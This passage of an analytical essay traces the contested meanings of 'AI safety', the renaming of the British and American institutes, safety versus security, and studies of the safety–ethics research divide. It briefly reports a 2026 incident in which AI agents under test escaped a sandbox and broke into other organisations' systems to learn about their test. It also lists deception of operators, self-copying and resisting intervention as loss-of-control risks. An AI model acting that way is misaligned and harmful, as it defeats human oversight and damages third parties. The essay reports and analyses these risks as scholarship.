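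Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept Watson from learning from patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a remarkably effective new drug on the evidence of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer treatment. Four cases would not have been enough to change Watson's advice. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

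These cases don't show how often accidents have organisational causes, since Raji and Dobbe picked them to fit the three problems. Even so, they sometimes fit poorly. Scalable oversight is about what to do when checking a system's work takes a lot of time or money, whereas Watson's difficulty was mostly a lack of suitable data. The car crashes support the argument best, because a researcher who studied only the software would have missed much of what the investigators found.

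Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, made the same complaint about the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He argued that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it and for what. Since a general-purpose model has no particular use, he called "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron, and suggested that hospitals, airlines and others whose mistakes can kill people may often do better with simpler tools. This is sensible advice for a hospital choosing software, but it is less useful to a company that has already released a general-purpose model to millions of users, because the company can't list every way people will use it.

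Kroll and colleagues complain that researchers such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks treat AI as an alien technology for which people must invent safety from scratch. One of their examples shows how much the communities have in common. An American healthcare program was supposed to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used past spending as a measure of need. Less money goes on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. A FAccT researcher would call this racial bias. A reader of "Concrete Problems" would recognise a wrong objective, and a system safety engineer would ask why an organisation worried about bias still chose that measure.

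Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject what they call the "Engineering Conception", the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They argue that it would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, because neither uses engineering methods. They also point out that traditional safety engineering does not deal with anything comparable to an AI that pursues its own goals.

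This objection affects Dobbe less than it may seem to. He wants AI safety to learn from engineers, but that doesn't mean only engineering counts. His version of engineering also includes law, management and the views of people a system might harm, so it can easily include licences. Arguments about machines that don't exist yet fit less well, since he and Raji wanted researchers to test their list of safety problems against real cases.

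### Replies from the narrower view

Someone who prefers a narrow meaning could reply that a field covering every harm has no methods of its own. Its students would have to learn some law, statistics, sociology and computer security, and an expert on face recognition couldn't easily judge a paper about treaties. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would accept this description, because they reject the Engineering Conception for tying the field to one set of methods. Public health is one respectable precedent for such a field, since people in it work on vaccines, sewers and seat belts, which have little in common except that they keep people alive.

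Public health officials can compare projects by counting deaths and years of healthy life. Funders who follow the Safety Conception need a similar measure, because they are supposed to rank projects by the harm they prevent. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. The second would stop a hiring program from unfairly rejecting 50,000 people. To choose, the funder must decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death, and must trust an estimate of "one in a million" that nobody can check. A funder who also counts future generations will value the first project far more.

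Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes will not prevent more harm than other work. Bostrom would expect the opposite, but both sides could accept the Safety Conception. If everyone adopted it, people would argue about what to fund first instead of what counts as AI safety. That might still be an improvement, because they would have to defend their estimates of how much harm each kind of work prevents.

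The other reply is that extreme risks need separate attention because people can't learn about them in the usual way. Kroll and colleagues quote a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that people often enforce a precaution only after a disaster. That method fails if nobody survives the first disaster. System safety also relies on other parts of the system to catch a faulty one, as when pilots make up for a bad forecast. Unlike a forecast, a superintelligence with the wrong goals might try to deceive the people relying on it.

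These are strong reasons to have specialists in extreme risk, but they don't justify ignoring safety science. Kroll and colleagues point out that before many famous disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, people in the responsible organisations already knew of the danger. Their warnings didn't reach the right people, or managers had grown used to the risk. Whether the likely result is a bad loan or human extinction, an engineer who finds signs that a model is deceiving its testers will also need managers who listen.

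Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that such specialists could work inside a broad field, where research on catastrophes would have to compete on its merits. They also observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess than work on future ones. They count this in favour of the broad field, but it could worry someone who fears extinction, because a committee choosing between the two will be tempted to fund the work it can assess more easily.

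## Governments adopt the name and then change it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini worried about whom a government would consult if it wanted experts on "AI safety". This was a practical concern, because governments had already made the phrase official. The British government held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes the same week. By the end of 2025, both institutes and the international network they belonged to had new names, and the later summits had dropped the word "safety" from theirs.

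### Bletchley Park and the first institutes

The summit's main result was a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it. New Zealand joined a year later.

One paragraph of the declaration lists safety as just one of the issues that governments need to address, alongside others such as human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy. The next paragraph deals with "particular safety risks" from frontier AI, which mostly means general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. The signatories thought these risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They thought the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", but did not mention extinction.

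The declaration therefore covered the concerns of both researchers who studied biased hiring software and those who feared superintelligence. The signatories called all the issues critically important, but their agenda for joint work covers frontier risks, so only the second group could expect much to follow from it. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023*, the British government likewise described the meeting's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The declaration also treats deliberate misuse as a safety risk, whereas "Concrete Problems" had listed abuse as a separate, related problem.

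Britain's AI Safety Institute was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), ministers gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted Good's remark that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." She also wanted the institute to make the discussion less speculative and more empirical. The institute would test advanced models and do research, but it would not regulate anyone or certify a system as safe.

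The founding paper gave the institute a wide remit, stating that "both AI safety and security are in scope". Its plans for early tests included biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as weapons and loss of control. The government evidently thought the work on bias would appeal to the public, since its press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave a check for bias in training data as its example of a technical tool the institute could provide.

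The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department tasked it with developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and with providing places where researchers could study both emerging risks and "known impacts". A summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) adds two tasks, mitigating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy.

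Some official advice in Washington went further towards the broad meaning. In *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024), the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) urged people to see AI as part of a larger system that includes its effects on society. The committee had heard from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and took its definition of a "sociotechnical system" from Joshua Kroll, both critics of how AI safety researchers usually framed the subject.

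The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 to connect such bodies. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The network's mission statement (2024) uses "AI safety" throughout without defining it. The launch was probably the high point of "AI safety" as an official term.

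### Paris and Munich, February 2025

The signatories at Bletchley expected "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used that title. South Korea called its May 2024 meeting the "AI Seoul Summit", though governments there still issued a statement on "AI safety science". France chose "AI Action Summit" for February 2025, and India chose "AI Impact Summit" for February 2026.

In Paris, two quite different agendas took attention away from "safety". France and India, the joint chairs, produced a statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", which was closer to AI ethics than to worries about superintelligence. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it, but the United States and Britain refused.

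The American vice-president, JD Vance, had a different objection to the old agenda. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, quotes him as saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". In The Spectator's transcript, he said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported his warning, aimed mainly at Europe, that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, noted with approval Vance's qualification that he was not saying all concerns about safety should "go out the window". Vance used "safety" to mean a cautious attitude to regulation more than any field of research.

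Three days later, on 14 February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. His Labour government had replaced the Conservative one that founded the institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

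Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement to the UK Parliament (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". We can check this claim against the original plan in the founding paper.

| What the institute planned to test in 2023 | Examples from the plan | Ministers' position in February 2025 |
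|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons | The main focus |
| Societal impacts | Biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation | Other programmes deal with bias and discrimination; no mention of privacy |
| System safety and security | Ways for attackers to break a model's safeguards | Not discussed separately |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-copying, resisting human intervention | Still included, as risks "from the models themselves" |

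The plan contradicts Kyle if he meant that the institute had never intended to work on bias. But the plan doesn't show what the staff went on to do, and he may have been right that bias was never central to their work. In his statement to Parliament, which was worded more carefully than the press release, he said only that the work didn't "centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as discrimination.

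### Safety and security

People usually distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car that is safe on an ordinary day is still insecure if a hacker can take over the steering. A medical program can be secure against data thieves but unsafe because it is biased and misjudges some patients.

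They explain why the distinction matters with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To protect it, she adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message using a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives, and if noise has changed a few letters, his number will almost certainly differ from hers. But if Eve intercepts the message and changes it on purpose, she can do what noise can't and calculate a new checksum to match, so Bob notices nothing. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a key known only to her and Bob.

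Testing a chatbot on thousands of ordinary questions may show that it rarely gives dangerous answers by accident, but reveals much less about what happens when someone spends a week looking for the one wording that will produce such an answer.

Many real cases involve both safety and security. If a hacker makes a car crash, a security failure has caused a safety failure. The reverse can also happen, as when propagandists exploit a bias that a model picked up by accident. Lin and colleagues add that the two aims can conflict, because publishing how a model works helps people find its mistakes but also helps attackers.

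Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a convincing scam. If he has to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, he is attacking the system, and Lin and colleagues call that a security problem. If the model has no safeguards and does as he asks, he hasn't attacked it, but he still intends harm, so the British institute would count the scam as a security risk. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from people or protecting people from others who use AI, and the institute's new remit relies heavily on the second meaning.

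An AI that acts against its developers' wishes is a third difficult case. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, even when the result could be human extinction, because no person intends the harm. But if such a system deceives its testers or breaks into a computer, defenders need the methods they would use against Eve. Calling this an accident describes the human intentions correctly, but it could lead an engineer to prepare for noise instead of an opponent.

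The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so it applies to a child's toy as well as to a national border. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* are similarly broad. Chinese writers who want to make the distinction have to specify whether they mean accidents or attacks. "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" would have the same literal translation, so the British renaming would not show in Chinese. A Chinese official who supports AI *anquan* may therefore have different harms in mind from an American who supports AI safety.

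### Was the British institute right to narrow its work?

The best argument for the narrower remit was already in the founding paper of 2023, which pointed out that only governments can run certain national security tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university can check whether a chatbot gives different career advice to men and women, but it can't easily check whether the chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work, because the people who know aren't allowed to share that information. An institute with limited staff therefore has good reason to concentrate on the tests that nobody else can run.

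Kyle added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. It supported technical and social remedies through a "Fairness Innovation Challenge" and had a programme on AI assurance, meaning ways to show that organisations use AI responsibly.

Critics thought the change narrowed the institute's work. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described the institute as dropping work on bias and free speech to focus on cybersecurity and crime, and connected this with Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, which the government had said lacked "practical clarity". TechRadar treated "safety" as the broader term because it includes misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, was more worried about the institute's new partners. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025)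 interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that these systems' vulnerabilities could themselves endanger national security.

The critics' case on bias is stronger than Kyle's answer suggests. The 2023 paper had objected that the companies building the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and that outsiders couldn't verify the results. That applies to tests for bias as much as to tests for weapons. Paying for remedies is useful, but neither of the programmes Kyle named was obviously going to examine new models before their release.

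The institute still worked on more than crime and cyberattacks, however. Kyle told Parliament that Britain must not ignore risks from the models themselves. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that its Alignment Project would fund 60 research projects, with £27 million available from the institute and its partners. Alignment research is mostly about machines that cause unintended harm, so it counts as safety research under Lin and colleagues' definition. The renamed institute therefore kept the subject that "AI safety" first referred to and dropped one that AI ethics researchers had wanted the name to include.

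### The American centre

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". His reason was more openly political than Kyle's. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But in the next sentence he said AI systems would stay "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" and saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

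Lutnick kept CAISI within NIST and gave it several of the old institute's tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for dangerous abilities. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also received tasks more related to international competition: looking for hidden back doors in adversaries' AI systems, comparing those systems with American ones, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. His list contains nothing about discrimination or privacy.

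Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the rebranding a major change that reflected the administration's priorities, but noted that CAISI would still evaluate the safety of systems. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* published a response that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Supporters of such a body had a motive for saying this, because an institute that seemed to be a leftover from the Biden administration would have been easier to close. But CAISI's remit supports their claim of continuity on weapons and cyberattacks.

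The word "demonstrable" could matter more than the missing word "safety". Testers can demonstrate that a model helps someone write malicious software, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a future superintelligence would escape human control. An official who read the remit strictly could therefore have excluded the founding community's main concern. But the phrase "such as" leaves the list open, and a risk can become demonstrable later.

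### The network and the science of measurement

The ten-member international network changed its name next. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) described the network in their headline as the "latest to drop 'safety' from name". The British government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep up with AI.

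This is a weak explanation, since testing had been one of the network's four priorities from the beginning. A likelier reason is that two of the leading members had by then dropped "safety" from their own names. "Measurement" was also a goal that governments could support whether they wanted to prevent catastrophes or help companies sell more software. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about making trust "the foundation of progress". NIST (2026), by contrast, said the United States was taking part to promote technical practices that favour innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

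This disagreement seems to have had little effect on the practical work, because governments that want to test for different things can still use a shared way of running tests. In February 2026 the members published points of consensus and open questions on automated tests of AI systems, and they later met in Seoul to continue the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

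NIST also used the new names for past events. In its 2026 announcement, it credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, about seven months before anyone had used the name CAISI. The announcement does not mention that the founder was then called the AI Safety Institute, or that the network had been a network of such institutes.

### The report that kept the word

The International AI Safety Report came out of the same summit but kept its name. In November 2023 a minister told the UK Parliament that the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 with "AI Safety" in the title.

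The report used "safety" broadly and, as Lin and colleagues point out, included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes." It used "security" more narrowly, for a system's resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of its code. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is therefore a safety problem in the report's terms, but a security problem in the British government's new vocabulary. Kyle nevertheless cited the report with approval when he explained the new name.

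The 2025 edition groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The 2026 edition, published in February of that year, keeps this structure. Malicious use covers crime involving AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of human control. The effects on society are those on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment each had their own section in 2025 but do not in 2026.

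The report therefore narrowed in some of the same ways as the renamed institutes, without changing its name. That weakens the idea that the word "safety" had kept work on social harms in scope. The report still covered effects on jobs, so a narrower remit needn't exclude everything social.

### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the computers of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for information about the test. The break-in was a security incident for Hugging Face, and because no person had ordered it, it was also a failure of safety and alignment for OpenAI. It was a real example of the third difficult case, and it made at least one form of losing control of an AI "demonstrable" in the ordinary sense of Lutnick's word.

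Later that month, Britain moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet of 22 July presents the move as part of a reorganisation that broke up the institute's old department, and doesn't connect it with the break-in. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that would have suited it under either name.

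Diplomats were still using the word "safety". In late September, representatives of the European Union and 20 countries signed a non-binding declaration that AI should remain under "human direction, oversight and control". They called for common international safety standards and incident reporting. China and the United States, which had both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The title refers to the founding community's old subject, superintelligence, but doesn't use that community's name for the work. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary. Its commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee sound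 more like company accounting than Friendly AI.

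## Where the views part, and what the evidence shows

At least eight meanings of "AI safety" and related names were in use by 2026, and they differ on fairly ordinary cases. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because its software misread the scene, and a hiring tool unfairly marks women down. Another AI pursues a goal its developers never intended. Spies copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so they can run it themselves. A chatbot leaves a distressed user feeling worse. Some governments draft a treaty to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

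The table shows whether work on each case would count under each meaning.

| Meaning | Car crash | Biased hiring tool | Unintended goal | Stolen weights | User's distress | Computing treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's field (2011) | No | No | If the AI is an AGI | Unclear | No | If it holds back AGI |
| Accidents (2016) | Yes | Arguably | If harmful | No | Yes | No |
| Intent alignment (2018) | No | No | Yes | No | Depends what the chatbot was trying to do | No |
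| AI governance (2018) | Rules only | Rules only | Rules only | Rules only | Rules only | Yes |
| AI existential safety (2020) | No | No | If it could cause extinction | If it could cause extinction | No | If it makes extinction less likely |
| Safety science | Yes | No | If it could cause injury or damage | If it could cause injury or damage | If severe | If it prevents injury or damage |
| Safety Conception (2025) | Yes | Yes | If harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
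| AI security, as protection from attack | Only if hacked | Only if hacked | No | Yes | No | No |

The Safety Conception, from *What Is AI Safety?*, is the only meaning that can include all six cases without turning them into questions about rules, and the only one that clearly includes the hiring tool. The meanings come closest to agreeing on the case of the unintended goal, which all of them except protection from attack include in some way.

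Some of the entries are debatable. "Concrete Problems" left fairness off its list of accidents, but in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, listed both discriminatory hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes as "accidental" harms (cited in Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*). Under intent alignment, the chatbot is hard to classify because the answer depends on whose wishes count. If it was trying to comfort the user and did it badly, it was aligned but incompetent. If it was trying to keep the user talking because its company wanted that, it was aligned with the company but not with the user.

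### Did the meaning broaden or narrow?

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, argue that "safety" has broadened as people have applied it to AI. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children against someone with less power. The concept later expanded to include milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act or an unintended one, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also expanded to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

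To show that the concept of safety has widened, Fearnley and Habli start from the safety engineers' definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They give three reasons for choosing this baseline. Many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of safety science. International standards, including those for electronic control systems and for cars, already use this definition. And safety engineers broadly agree on what "safety" means, which makes it easier to see when somebody uses the word differently.

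Compared with that baseline, they find two big horizontal additions: systemic injustice, meaning harm that unfair social structures do to whole groups of people, and existential risk. Their evidence for the first includes the plan for Britain's AI Safety Institute and a 2023 article in *Science*, where Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights and social justice.

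The vertical change concerns mental health. Safety engineers have long counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as a harm, and they study how a cluttered cockpit display can overload a pilot. Researchers now propose safety tests for a chatbot's effect on its users' mood and emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli think that technology drove much of this change, because people were unlikely to become emotionally dependent on a machine that could not hold a conversation. They add that an effect that is minor for most people can be serious for a vulnerable user. Some of the vertical creep is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, since if a chatbot drives a depressed person to self-harm, the injury would have counted under the old definition too.

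Whether existential risk is an example of concept creep depends on whose earlier usage we take as the original. It looks like a recent addition if we start from safety science, which was about cars and power stations. If we start from Yampolskiy's usage in 2011, existential risk was there from the beginning and car crashes were added later. Bias and low mood are later additions from either starting point, so the evidence for widening is fairly strong for those two.

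Even by the standards of safety science, only part of existential risk is new. The engineers' definition already covers extinction, and extinction isn't an example of vertical creep, which means including *milder* harms. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of people's autonomy and of their ability to create value. Bostrom would consider it a catastrophe if machines kept everyone healthy but made all the important decisions, while a traditional safety engineer might see no safety problem. Including these losses is a horizontal addition to the definition.

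Safety science is a sensible baseline for the word "safety" but a poor one for the phrase "AI safety". Most of the people who first used the phrase regularly were not safety engineers, and even Yampolskiy demanded proof instead of acceptable risk. Fearnley and Habli's strongest reason for their baseline is that researchers now describe AI safety as an extension of safety science. But many of those researchers, such as Dobbe, are saying what the field *should* learn from engineers, which is not evidence of what its founders meant. In a footnote, Fearnley and Habli say that their comparison covers both change over time and the difference between safety in general and AI safety in particular. That difference doesn't show that either group changed the word's meaning, since they could have used it differently from the start.

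The fear of uncontrollable machines is older than any of these usages. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the catastrophe" of their dominance nearer. His warning weakens the claim that people recently attached this fear to an engineering subject, though it doesn't show what "AI safety" meant 51 years later.

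The broader meanings also did not replace the narrow one. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews conducted with people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. The main questions included which research direction would "reduce existential risk the most" and what mistakes "the AI safety community" had made. The interviewer evidently expected participants to see the community's aim as preventing an existential catastrophe. During the same months, the British government was using the name for plans that included tests for discrimination. So the phrase gained meanings between 2011 and 2023, some official bodies later narrowed theirs, and many people in the founding community kept the one they had.

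A dated collection of texts would settle more of this. Researchers could take, say, 200 documents from each year since 2011 that use the words "AI safety", hide the dates, and have readers record which harms each document includes. Psychologists have already studied changes in the meaning of other harm-related words. The collection would have to follow some of the same organisations over many years, because the average meaning can shift when new people start using the phrase. If FAccT researchers began writing "AI safety" in 2023 while MIRI's usage stayed the same, the average meaning would broaden even though nobody had changed what they meant by it.

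### Are AI safety and AI ethics separate communities?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including the largest ones in machine learning and the two main ones in AI ethics. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that contained a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

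A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the rest were mixed. The two pure groups made up 45% and 46% of the papers, and fewer than 10% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, by adding up the keywords in all of each author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking co-authors.

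They found that 83.1% of the collaborations in this network were between people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide lowers each side's percentage but is counted only once in the total. For each collaboration across the divide, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83%, are between people on the same side. If two groups of equal size chose partners at random, about 50% of collaborations would be expected to be within the same group.

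This gap is too large to ignore, but the method exaggerates it. Suppose a safety researcher and an ethics researcher each have two papers, including one they wrote together. The joint paper makes up roughly half of each person's record, so their labels will tend to be similar because they collaborated. Two pure authors from opposite sides could never have written a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety keywords and only ethics keywords.

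The 83.1% must therefore include mixed authors, presumably each counted on the side they lean towards, although Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration between people "exclusively focused" on one field or the other. The fields look separate when measured by co-authorship, but 51% of the regular authors in the network had published on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, it fell to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks. Most of this fragility seems to arise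 because a few people write many papers with many colleagues, and it would probably appear in many other fields.

The distances between individual researchers also show a less clear-cut division than the word "schism" suggests. A chain of co-authors connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers within five steps, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. If researchers had been assigned to the two fields at random, the figure for cross-field pairs would have been 21.5%, so the fields are somewhat separate, but ethics researchers are also quite scattered among themselves.

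The results also depend on how Roytburg and Miller drew the boundary between safety and ethics. They put "AI governance" on the ethics list, so the treaty on computing power would count as ethics, although Dafoe developed AI governance as a companion to AI safety. They put "explainability" on the safety list, although many ethics researchers study how to explain a program's decision to the person it affects. They acknowledge that different categories could give different numbers and that co-authorship doesn't show whether people read each other's work. The study also leaves out journals, preprints and the forums where much of the founding community publishes.

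Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's field. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from their earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model graded each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without really confronting the differences, 59 tried to build something that served both, and 32 attacked the other side, 26 of them written by ethics researchers.

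The word "disengaged" makes the result sound more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their grading also counts a paper as disengaged if the subject never comes up. Somebody writing about mislabelled photographs may have no reason to discuss AI ethics. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers at least mentioned the other field. The grades are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, their grades at first agreed only moderately with the model's. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own grades where they found them convincing, so the higher agreement they report afterwards is not an independent check.

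AI safety and AI ethics have a lot of subject matter in common. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, weak governance and unreliable tests. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks never define what they claim to measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true may instead be detecting whether the sentence contains the word "not". These complaints are much the same, but the two groups mostly make them to different audiences.

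The fields overlap most directly on value alignment. About 30% of the 59 papers that tried to combine them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A typical project uses a technique from safety, such as training a model on people's preferences, to study a question from ethics, such as whose preferences it should follow. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. That may be because there is less to argue about, since people who disagree about whose values an AI should have can still agree that a stranger shouldn't be able to trick it.

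In an August 2026 study, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, 77 of whom said they worked in more than one area. Technical researchers collaborated least outside their own discipline. Respondents also rated four possible harms from AI, including biased decisions, the loss of human skills, and extinction. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about how severe the risks were, which suggests that the main division between technical and sociotechnical researchers is not about which harms matter. Governance researchers stood out only because they thought the risks were more imminent.

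They differed more over methods. The study was mainly about research with human participants, and technical researchers saw less advantage in it over methods such as automated tests than sociotechnical researchers did. Some of the reasons were practical. One interviewee said that a computational paper could cost less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a planned $300,000 experiment with people after losing a grant. Others described supervisors who discouraged research with people. A philosopher or ethicist among the 17 interviewees said of the two fields that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

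This evidence comes from a sample that probably under-represents people who think extinction risk is nonsense, since they had less reason to attend the joint conference where Bo and colleagues did most of their recruiting. Even so, a governance researcher there thought the conference favoured safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". The study's categories also don't match the divide exactly, since technical researchers can study fairness and governance researchers can worry about extinction.

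The three studies support a limited version of the claim that the communities are separate. Their members mostly write with people on their own side and seldom discuss the other side's arguments, but a large share have worked on both subjects. The two communities seem to differ in training, methods and meeting places at least as much as in what they fear. But we can't tell from these studies how unusual this is. If the same methods showed that computer vision and language researchers were just as far apart, the 83% figure would be an ordinary result of specialisation. It would also help to label authors by something that doesn't depend on their joint papers, such as what they published before they met, and to survey a random sample of authors from both fields, including people who avoid joint conferences.

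### Does a wide name win acceptance or blur the purpose?

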